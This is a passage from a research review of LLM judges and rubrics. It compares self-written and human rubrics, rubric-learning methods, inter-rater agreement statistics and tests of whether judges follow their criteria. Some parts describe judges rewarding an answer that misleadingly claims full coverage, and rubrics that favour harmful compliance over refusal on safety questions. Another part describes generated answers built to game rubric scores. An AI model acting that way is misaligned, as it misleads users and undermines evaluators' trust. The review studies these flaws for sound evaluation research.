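The recall figures are more worrying. Even the best method missed almost half of the criteria people considered essential, and CheckEval starts from broad criteria that people chose. Zhang and colleagues call the last column a hallucination rate, which seems too harsh. The human rubrics are short by design, and if a method writes 15 criteria where people wrote 5, about two thirds will have no match even if it finds all 5. Some of the extra criteria may be sensible, but they can still do harm because each one that the worse answer satisfies counts in its favour.

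Spending more computation on self-written rubrics didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics per question, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 samples to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. When the models revised their rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.6%, then fell to 58.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly with each revision. The models seem to overlook the same requirements each time they write a rubric. Adding human criteria helped much more: two drawn at random from the human rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

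More elaborate methods also have low accuracy. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested six automatic methods on RubricBench, including an agent free to choose its own procedure. Their accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 59.8%, even though the paper counted only pairs whose two scores clearly differed.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found a similar mismatch on health questions in *RubricRAG*. They used HealthBench, where physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. A Qwen model's rubrics matched the physicians' poorly when it had no examples.

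### An impossible request, and requests to refuse

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries in all cases. The annotators considered covering all cases unrealistic. Under their rubric, an answer should admit this, state which queries it does and doesn't support, and provide code that works for the supported ones.

The model's rubric is based on a literal reading of the request and makes "all cases" a requirement. It also includes requirements the user never stated, such as a particular parsing library and design pattern.

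Answer A claims to handle every query but converts only some. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set. B wins under the human rubric because A's claim is misleading, but A wins under the model's rubric because it looks like a complete implementation and B's honesty about being incomplete counts against it. The judge applies its criteria correctly in both cases, so the different verdicts come from the rubrics.

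Judges using their own rubrics fail in the same way on safety questions. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3% of them correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human rubrics. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the figures were 31.3% and 95.0%. When the right response is to refuse, a rubric that lists everything the user asked for gives a higher score to the answer that complies.

The instructions for writing the rubric may be part of the problem. They describe the model as a specialist in instruction-following and ask for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that follows them will naturally turn a harmful request into a list of things to deliver. In a later study, Gemini-3-Flash scored 50.0% on the same safety questions with a prompt that asks for likely failures as well as requirements. That is still poor, and there are only about 80 safety pairs, but the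 prompt clearly matters.

### When the judge has the right criteria

Even with human-written rubrics, the LLM judges' accuracy levelled off at around 85%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from debatable labels, since people using the same rubrics reached only 92%. Others come from how the LLM judges used the rubrics.

One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. Another rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Answer A used the format but invented the player, and the judge picked it because it met four items out of five, as if all five mattered equally. In a third case, both answers met every item, so the judge made up a new criterion to separate them.

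One remedy is to have a program add up the result. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, train a small model to write two kinds of criteria, hard rules and principles. The judge gives each hard rule s_i a 0 or 1 and each principle s_j a score from 0 to 100, and the program computes

S = Σ s_i + (1 / (101 × |P|)) × Σ s_j,

where the first sum runs over hard rules, the second over principles, and |P| is the number of principles. The second part can never reach 1, so no amount of good explanation makes up for one extra broken rule. With the complete replacement as a hard rule, and the other hard rules tied, this formula would have reversed the verdict on the replacement code. It wouldn't have settled the quarterback case, where each answer broke at least one essential rule. Nor does it help if the judge marks an item wrongly, which later sections take up with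 controlled tests of whether judges apply their criteria.

### Do self-written rubrics help at all?

RubricBench's figures have limited relevance to everyday use because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs on which judges tend to fail, which gives a better rubric more room than usual to improve accuracy. On ordinary pairs, a judge may already be right 90% of the time, and a human rubric could then add at most 10 points rather than 27.

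In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on RubricBench with their own prompts and also ran it on less selective benchmarks. The gain from self-written rubrics almost disappeared on RubricBench.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% |
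| gpt-oss-20b | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Three judges improved and four got worse, and the average barely changed. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI judge in the table, did not improve. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in the first study and 56.1% in the second, so its own rubric appeared to raise its accuracy in the first study and lower it in the second.

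The two papers print nearly identical no-rubric prompts, and both prompts ask for reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues describe their no-rubric judges as answering without intermediate reasoning. If the judges did answer that way, it could explain the low starting point, and some of the reported gain would come from reasoning before answering.

Self-written rubrics clearly reduced accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench. Across their twelve categories, gpt-oss-120b averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own rubrics. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7% on easy chat questions, but rose slightly, from 67.5% to 70.2%, on questions about following precise instructions, where the request contains most of what matters.

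A likely reason is that the prompt told the judge to use only the rubric. If the rubric leaves out the decisive point, the judge has to ignore it, even if it would otherwise have noticed it. This can do more harm on ordinary pairs, where the judge's overall impression is usually right. Letting the judge depart from its rubric for a stated reason might do less damage, but it would also give up some of the consistency that a fixed rubric is supposed to bring.

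### Learning criteria from earlier preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe what a good answer looks like in general. These rubrics always include clarity and completeness, which two decent answers will both have. A useful criterion has to distinguish between answers of similar quality. Sun and colleagues' method, Support Vector Rubrics, collects such criteria from answers that people have already compared.

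For each pair of answers in which one is known to be better, a language model proposes two to six criteria that the better answer meets more fully. A program then merges near-duplicates into a shared bank of about a thousand criteria.

The method then learns which criteria suit which request. A small neural network looks at the words in the request x and gives each criterion i a weight α_i(x), most of them zero. A second weight, w_i, is the same for every request and reflects how useful the criterion is overall. For two answers a and b, the judge decides whether each passes criterion i and which is better on it. This gives a score z_i between −1.25 and 1.25. A difference in passing counts for 1, and the preference for 0.25. The margin is

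F(x, a, b) = Σ α_i(x) · w_i · z_i(x, a, b),

and the judge prefers a if F is positive.

The network might pick two criteria to compare the first two egg answers again. "Mentions what changes the time" has α = 0.6 and w = 2, and "is brief" has α = 0.4 and w = 1. Answer A fails the first criterion and B passes it, so z = −1.25. Both answers are brief enough, but A is briefer, so z = 0.25 on the second. The margin is 0.6 × 2 × (−1.25) + 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = −1.4, so B wins.

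Training adjusts the weights to give the preferred answers positive margins. The pairs that remain wrong or nearly tied are the "support pairs" in the method's name, a term borrowed from support vector machines, which draw a boundary using the cases closest to it. For each support pair, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The method then looks for criteria that would show the new answer is worse, adds them to the bank and drops criteria that contribute little. Sun and colleagues ran three such rounds.

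For each new question, the network picks six criteria based on the question alone, so the criteria are fixed before the judge sees any answers, as with a self-written rubric.

On RubricBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 82.8% with this method, compared with 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with its own. The bank also worked for four judges not used in its training, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. On the ordinary benchmarks it averaged 87.2%, about the same as with no rubric.

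Sun and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure their effect on accuracy. Asking what makes a good answer, instead of what separates two answers, cut accuracy to 73.5%. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weight cut it to 64.3%, so weighting the criteria correctly matters even more than choosing the right ones. Using only the top criterion gave 81.5% accuracy.

### How far to trust the 82.8%

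The method's training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with the test benchmarks, which cut 4.86% of the data and left 36,591 examples. This should remove copies, but the remaining pairs still reflect the same annotators' preferences, and the bank may encode those preferences along with better criteria.

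The breakdown by category is some evidence that familiarity with HelpSteer3 doesn't explain the result. If it did, the bank should do best in general, STEM and code, the three categories that share their names with parts of HelpSteer3. Instead, it solved seven fewer pairs than the human rubrics in those categories and four more in the rest.

On RubricBench, science and maths criteria were selected only 2 times and coding criteria 32 times, out of more than 45,000 selections. Some science criteria are too specific to reuse, such as one that requires a particular probability formula. Yet accuracy on science and coding pairs was above 82%. Nearly all of these pairs must have been judged with general criteria, and it isn't obvious why those criteria work so well on them.

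The bank also doesn't reproduce human judgment, even though the two methods' total accuracy is nearly the same. On 26.8% of the pairs, one method was right and the other wrong, and each was right on about half of these. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The bank led the judge to prefer an answer that listed suggestions, because it had clear bullet points, while the human rubric required the revised text itself. In another case, the user wanted a short, polite email, and the human rubric led the judge to prefer a longer one with topics the user hadn't asked for.

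Reusing human rubrics has had more modest results. In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) break the human rubrics for 917 RubricBench questions into reusable requirements, such as staying within a budget, and give the model the relevant ones when it writes a rubric for a new question. The model can then reuse a check on extra fees from a restaurant question in its rubric for a hotel question. On 230 held-out questions, accuracy rose from 47.08% to 53.34%, which closed 22% of the gap to human rubrics. Showing the model rubrics from similar questions was less reliable. In two of five settings, the resulting rubrics were no closer to the human ones.

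Both methods give the judge outside knowledge of what has mattered before. Sun and colleagues' gain might be much larger because they had far more examples to learn from, and those examples recorded which answer people preferred.

### Before or after reading the answers

A judge that reads the answers before writing its criteria may form a preference and then write criteria to justify it. Writing the criteria first prevents this.

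Liu and Wang also warn that criteria drawn from the differences between answers leave out whatever those answers have in common. If every draft about boiling an egg says ten minutes, comparing the drafts will never produce the rule that the time must be right. The rubric then can't be used to mark down a later answer for recommending three minutes.

The drawback of writing criteria before reading the answers is that the judge has to predict what will matter. From the egg question alone, it might require a correct time and clear instructions, which both A and B provide. It may not consider altitude until it reads B.

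Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, therefore write new criteria for every pair. A general guideline, which they call a meta-rubric, says what kinds of criteria to write and which failures are unacceptable. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers and uses the guideline to turn them into criteria with weights w_k. It compares the answers on each criterion with a score v_k from −2 to 2, and a program computes the weighted average

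s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k.

The judge does this in both orders, and if the results conflict, the program records the answers as equal.

Jia and colleagues tested three ways of getting the criteria, with the same Qwen judge, on RewardBench2 and the Chinese part of PPE.

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Both answers, without listing differences first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
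| Both answers, after listing differences | 90.7% | 82.3% |

This is the best direct evidence for waiting, because neither benchmark went through RubricBench's filter and the gains of 4.5 and 6.8 points are large for judges that are already fairly accurate.

The comparison may be a little unfair to question-only criteria, though. Jia and colleagues improved their guideline by testing versions of it on about 2,000 labelled pairs. They probably used the full system for these tests, which would have tuned the guideline for judges that can see both answers. The full system scored 85.4% on RewardBench2 with the original guideline, slightly below question-only criteria with the improved one. A guideline tuned for question-only use might have narrowed the gap.

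Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that sees both answers may form a hidden preference, and that listing the differences first reduces this risk without removing it. Writing new criteria for every pair also risks the situational preference that SAGE's single rubric per question was meant to prevent, and accuracy on separate pairs can't reveal this problem. Jia and colleagues don't report how often their system's verdicts form circles. Their training runs compare every draft with a single reference answer, so circles can't appear there.

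People also change their criteria as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their idea of what the criteria should be. The paper calls this criteria drift and concludes that some criteria depend on the outputs people see and can't be settled in advance. The study was small and only looked at people, but it suggests that the first version of any rubric, whether written by a person or a model, will have gaps.

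The practitioners were refining one standard for a whole task, so their experience doesn't support writing a new rubric for every pair. A judge could do the same by reading a sample of answers, revising its rubric once, and applying the final version to every pair, including those it had already judged. It would learn about altitude from B and then hold A and C to the same standard.

Roughly, Rubricon uses sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model to write and prune one rubric per question, then applies that rubric to new answers. Tkachenko and colleagues also ran an existing rubric writer with and without extra context, which included sample answers and any available reference material. With the context, its rubrics ranked answers more like the experts' rubrics did on three of four benchmarks, and less like them on the fourth. Accuracy on RubricBench hardly changed, at 52.4% with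 the context and 52.9% without it. Reading some answers first can therefore help a model write better criteria, but not reliably.

Whether criteria are set before or after seeing the answers may matter less than knowing which differences people care about. RubricBench's annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the two answers, and the network in Support Vector Rubrics selects criteria without access to them, yet both did far better than a model working from the question alone. The annotators had long experience of evaluating answers, and the network selects from a bank of criteria derived from thousands of labelled comparisons.

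Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better criteria. When Liu and Wang trained their rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer, accuracy improved but the rubrics became less like those of experts. A rubric can lead the judge to the right answer for reasons an expert wouldn't give, and it may then fail on answers unlike those used in training.

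## Studies of agreement among judges and with people

Two LLM judges may disagree because a criterion is vague. If a summary has to be "relevant", one judge may require it to include every main event and another may penalize every minor detail. A clearer criterion should make these judges agree more, but they could agree on an interpretation that people don't share. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure agreement among judges and agreement with people separately.

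### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement, the p_o in Cohen's kappa, can be high just because one verdict is common. If a judge and a person each pass 90 of 100 answers and fail the rest, they would be expected to agree on about 82 even if their verdicts were unrelated.

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 |

If two raters grade the same 100 answers, each passes 90, and they give the same grade on 90, their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. Two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each rater had passed only half of the answers and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

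The low figure reflects a real weakness, since the two agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them failed. But when one verdict is rare, a few items can change kappa a lot, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement. Kappa and raw agreement often differ widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

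For more than two raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In the example above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also allows for missing scores, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 3 against a 7 as worse than a 5 against a 6. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applies it to repeated runs of one judge, to measure how well the judge agrees with itself.

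Some studies use rank correlations instead, such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. These measure whether two raters put the answers in the same order, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high can still get a perfect correlation of 1.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

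| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges evidently share some standard that the human raters don't. The gap was far smaller for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, but one such criterion is weak evidence for a general rule.

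Averaging several judges narrowed the gap between judges and people. To compare them fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one human rater and measured how well that person and the judges each matched the average of the other two raters. For linguistic acceptability, the correlations, calculated from the angles they report, are about 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges and 0.43 for the held-out person. They extrapolate that no number of similar judges would do as well as the held-out person on either subjective criterion, but for hallucinations the predicted shortfall is only about 0.01, too small to support a firm conclusion.

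### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement among judges can show which parts of a rubric need rewriting. Their method uses no human labels to choose or edit criteria:

1. A language model splits the rubric into small criteria.
2. Five judges mark a sample of answers on each criterion, and a program counts how often pairs of judges disagree.
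3. The program selects the most contested criteria, up to half of the list and never more than five.
4. The model rewrites each one after reading the answers that split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.

Han and Kim chose two main outcomes in advance, alpha among the five judges and agreement with people. They also decided to count a rise in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval was above zero. The tests used news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chatbot dialogue from USR.

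| Dataset | Alpha, original | Alpha, clarified | Human agreement, original | Human agreement, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| USR | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

The human columns use a different statistic for each dataset (Kendall's tau, F1 and Spearman's rho), so they only allow comparisons within a row.

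Alpha met its target only on SummEval, where it rose by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092), while agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The clarified rubric may have brought the judges very slightly closer to the experts, but by much less than it increased their agreement with each other. The HealthBench result is weak evidence about the method, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items.

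A control shows that the choice of criteria affected alpha, which stayed at 0.572 on SummEval when the model rewrote the same number of less contested criteria. But agreement with experts was higher in the control than when the model rewrote the most contested criteria (0.516 against 0.494), and agreement with people was also slightly higher in the control on the other two datasets. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they give no reason to expect that rewriting the most contested criteria most improves agreement with people.

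Han and Kim's explanation is that the rewriting model has to choose one reading of a vague criterion without information about which one people had in mind. If judges disagree about whether a "complete" answer to the egg question must mention altitude, the model can require altitude or make it optional, and either choice will make the judges agree. The judges' earlier verdicts don't indicate which choice matches the human raters. The rewriting model also came from the same family as three of the five judges, which may have made a shared reading more likely.

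The clearer rubric made only some judges more consistent with themselves. On SummEval, the two small judges from OpenAI and Google repeated their scores more often, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated theirs less often.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find vague criteria and a small set of human labels to settle what those criteria mean. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) offers some support for adding human information. When judges saw human annotations of other answers to the same prompt, they agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels. The result on agreement with the researchers' labels comes from only 30 test items.

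### Consistency within a model and across models

A model might apply criteria it wrote itself more consistently than criteria written by someone else. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, write rubrics for four datasets. Each model then scored 50 items from each dataset twice, once with the rubric alone and once with some scored examples added to the prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores measures the model's consistency with itself. The figures below are averages over the five models.

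| Dataset | Self-consistency, self-written rubric | Self-consistency, human rubric | Correlation with people, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, dialogue | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2, instructions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, news summaries | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| SumPubMed, biomedical summaries | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

On every dataset, models using human rubrics matched their own scores better than they matched people's, and the gap was widest on biomedical summaries. Self-written rubrics gave more consistent scores than human ones only on SummEval, so the averages don't support the paper's conclusion that models apply their own rubrics more reliably.

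Siro and colleagues also had all five models apply rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written. On dialogue, Llama's criteria produced alphas of 0.73 to 0.81 and GPT-4o's 0.39 to 0.78. On biomedical summaries, no criterion from either model had an alpha above 0.19, and several were below zero. The human rubric did little better, with a maximum of 0.26, so the low agreement is due at least partly to the task or the models' knowledge of it.

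Siro and colleagues measured agreement with people only under the human rubrics, so their results can't show whether a model's scores move closer to people's or further away when it uses its own criteria. RubricBench compared model-written and human-written criteria and found a large advantage for the human-written ones.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested two small, locally run judges, which scored 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100, with the same rubric. Nine people scored the same answers. The judges almost always repeated their scores exactly, but their scores were still far from people's opinion.

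| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with people. The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human scores can't explain this gap.

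That figure is unusually high for ratings of open-ended answers. All the answers came from a very small GPT-2 model, and perhaps many were so plainly good or bad that people easily agreed on them. Both judges did fairly well on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678, but poorly on reasoning, with correlations of 0.076 and 0.130. Stronger judges scoring answers from modern models might behave differently.

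### Auditing a rubric and repairing it with preferences

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels to repair rubrics, focusing on those that a judge reuses across many prompts. It tests both the wording of a rubric and the judge that results from it. A judge using a sensible-sounding rubric, such as one that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, may still give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30.

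The audit has four parts. First, three models check whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it covers only one thing. Second, reliability tests measure agreement among judges, changes between repeated runs and the effect of rewording a criterion. Third, a preference-fit test measures how often the judge picks the preferred answer in a labelled pair. Fourth, in a robustness test, one model writes answers designed to score highly while violating a criterion's purpose, and another checks which of the high-scoring answers actually violate it.

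PReMISE can also write the rubric. A model lists criteria on which the answers in each of 1,000 pairs differ, and a program groups and merges these into about 20. Some criteria distinguish the answers without predicting which is preferred. For example, many pairs might differ in brevity, with the shorter answer preferred only half the time. The preference repair scores both answers in each pair on every criterion and keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher often enough.

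Across three judges and four datasets, this repair raised accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6% but lowered agreement among judges (alpha) from 0.531 to 0.499. A separate repair rewrites criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score of any answer with a false claim. It cut the share of successful cheating answers from 46.4% to 36.0%, but accuracy stayed at about 65%.

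Judges with no rubric did about as well as judges with the repaired rubric, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. In the table, "verdict only" means the judge read the rubric and picked an answer, and "by criterion" means it scored each criterion first.

| Judge and prompt | No rubric | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, verdict only | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
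| Kimi K2.5, verdict only | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, by criterion | 70.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, verdict only | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, by criterion | 68.7% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The table omits DeepSeek-V3's by-criterion results because that judge often did not answer in the required format when it had no rubric. In the other five cases, the repair mostly undid damage from the original rubric.

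Most of the improvement also came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from a language model. Accuracy rose by about 10.6 points on average there, but by only about 1.4 points on the three datasets with human labels. Preference repair can evidently remove bad criteria, but Roy and colleagues don't show that the repaired rubric makes a judge agree with people more than it would with no rubric.

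### When people disagree too

One objection to all these comparisons is that human labels are themselves inconsistent, and a judge can't match every rater on an item when the raters disagree. SAGE found that different people often gave conflicting verdicts on close pairs. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that the share of items with low agreement among human raters ranged from 3% to 50% across three benchmarks.

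Disagreement among people limits how well a judge can correlate with them, but the limit is higher than the correlation between two people. In the Indian-language study, the correlation between raters was 0.357 for linguistic acceptability. If two raters share an underlying opinion and differ only through independent random errors of similar size, a judge that captured that opinion exactly would have a correlation of √0.357, or about 0.60, with either rater. The actual judges reached 0.207. Random errors in the labels therefore don't explain why the judges agreed with people so much less than people agreed with each other.

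The comparison also has to use the same kind of target for judges and people, because an average of several raters is less noisy than one rater and so easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three people instead of one person on task quality, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519. The easier target alone would have put the judges above the correlation of 0.474 between two people.

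A judge sometimes agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a chatbot's answer violated a particular rule. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

People can also disagree systematically, because different groups apply different standards. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with two sets of ratings for the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted it no better than the judge's scores did. Low agreement with one group may therefore mean that the judge follows another group's standard.

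Han and Kim compared their judges only with SummEval's experts, so the clarified rubric could have moved the judges' ratings closer to the crowdworkers' without Han and Kim noticing. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whose standard the judges are supposed to apply, which can't be determined from agreement among judges.

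## Controlled tests of whether judges apply their criteria

A rubric that matches people's priorities can still fail if the judge doesn't apply it. In RubricBench, some judges noticed that an answer broke a requirement in the human-written rubric but picked that answer anyway. Ordinary benchmarks can't show how often this happens, because a wrong verdict may also come from bad criteria, a debatable label or a gap in the judge's knowledge. The studies below either use cases where the rubric can be applied correctly in only one way, or change only how the judge receives the rubric.

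### When criteria conflict

Many rubrics list criteria without stating which matters most. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what judges do when such criteria favor different answers. Its benchmark, TradeoffBench, has 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. A program checks whether each answer passes or fails each of five criteria. In 2,566 pairs, one answer wins on at least one criterion and loses on none. In 289, the two answers do equally well on every criterion. In the other 1,345, the criteria conflict because each answer wins on at least one.

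One task asks which number is larger, 66 or 11.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct number | Pass | Pass |
| Includes two required supporting facts | Pass | Fail |
| Uses the required format | Pass | Pass |
| Has at most nine words | Fail | Pass |
| Includes the word "AZURE" | Pass | Pass |

Let x_k be 1 if only A passes criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they do equally well. With weights w_k that add up to 1, A's lead over B is

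Σ w_k x_k = w_2 − w_4.

A wins by 0.2 if the supporting facts have a weight of 0.3 and the word limit 0.1, but B wins by 0.2 if the weights are swapped. The rubric gives no weights, so it supports neither winner. Pan and colleagues treat a winner as justified only if it wins under every set of weights the rubric allows.

In the first test, six open-weight models judged which answer was better overall and could declare a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, they picked a winner 96.6% to 100% of the time. Most people would probably pick one too, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But without fixed priorities, nothing prevents a judge's preferences from changing with the situation. On another set of 895 conflicts, even the single set of weights that best fitted each judge contradicted 12.6% to 32.0% of its choices. Some of these contradictions are probably due to position bias, because the judge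 with the worst fit, Phi-4-14B, also changed its verdict most often when the answers swapped places.

In a stricter test, the judges saw only which answer won each criterion, not the answers themselves. A rule required them to return "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, and explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes. All six models correctly handled every pair without a conflict, but they still picked winners in many of the 1,345 conflicts.

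| Judge | Picked a winner | Same answer in both orders | Whichever was labelled A, in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% | 0% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |

The third column totals 577 choices that stayed the same after a swap, and all of them favored the answer that won more criteria. These judges evidently fell back on the majority vote that the rule had banned. GLM-4-9B more often just picked A, so an unresolved conflict can also let position bias affect the choice.

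These models are fairly small and ran without reasoning. With reasoning, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, judged conflicting pairs 400 times, reading the full answers. It never picked a winner when it had the explicit rule, but it picked one 176 times when the prompt left the priorities open. In 119 of those cases, it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice. Even a model that reasons well enough to follow a rule for conflicts can't know which rule the rubric's author would have chosen if the prompt doesn't state it.

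The remedy is to write down the priorities among the criteria and have a program apply them. The egg rubric from the SAGE section states its priorities by using brevity only to break ties. If a rubric has no priorities, the program picks an answer that scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. Otherwise, it reports that the answers are equal or that the rubric doesn't determine which is better. This needs no calls beyond those that produce the criterion scores.

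If leaving many pairs undecided is impractical, people can allow limited trade-offs between criteria. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four criteria and also named an overall winner. They required each criterion's weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4. This settles any three-to-one conflict, because the lone criterion can weigh at most 0.4 and the other three together weigh at least 0.6. The share of decided comparisons rose from 78.0% to 80.5%. The extra decisions contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for decisions that needed no trade-off.

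However, a program can't correct the scores it receives. In another test, Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs from the MultiPref dataset on which four human raters all saw the same conflict among helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Under the explicit rule, every verdict should have been "underdetermined". GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. Each of these verdicts followed from the judge's own criterion scores, which didn't show the conflict that the raters saw.

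Criterion scores from different raters aren't interchangeable either. When a program applied the same rule to a MultiPref rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When the program used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the result contradicted that preference in 28.8% of cases.

### Verdicts that don't follow from the criterion scores

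Many prompts ask the judge for criterion scores and an overall verdict in the same reply. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues measured how closely the two are linked in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The judge compared each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. It rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that question, and then gave its verdict. The ratings and the verdict used a five-level scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

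Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each verdict o_i from the five ratings f_ij with a linear regression:

o_i = β₀ + Σ β_j f_ij + ε_i.

The β_j are the weights that best fit the judge's verdicts, and ε_i is the part that the ratings don't predict. The share of the variation in verdicts that the ratings explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²,

where ô_i is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. A judge that always averaged its five ratings would have an R² of 1. The paper calls R² schematic adherence, and 1 − R² is the unexplained variance. A second version of the regression allowed for squares and products of ratings, but this raised R² by less than 0.04 for every judge. The table uses the better of the two versions.

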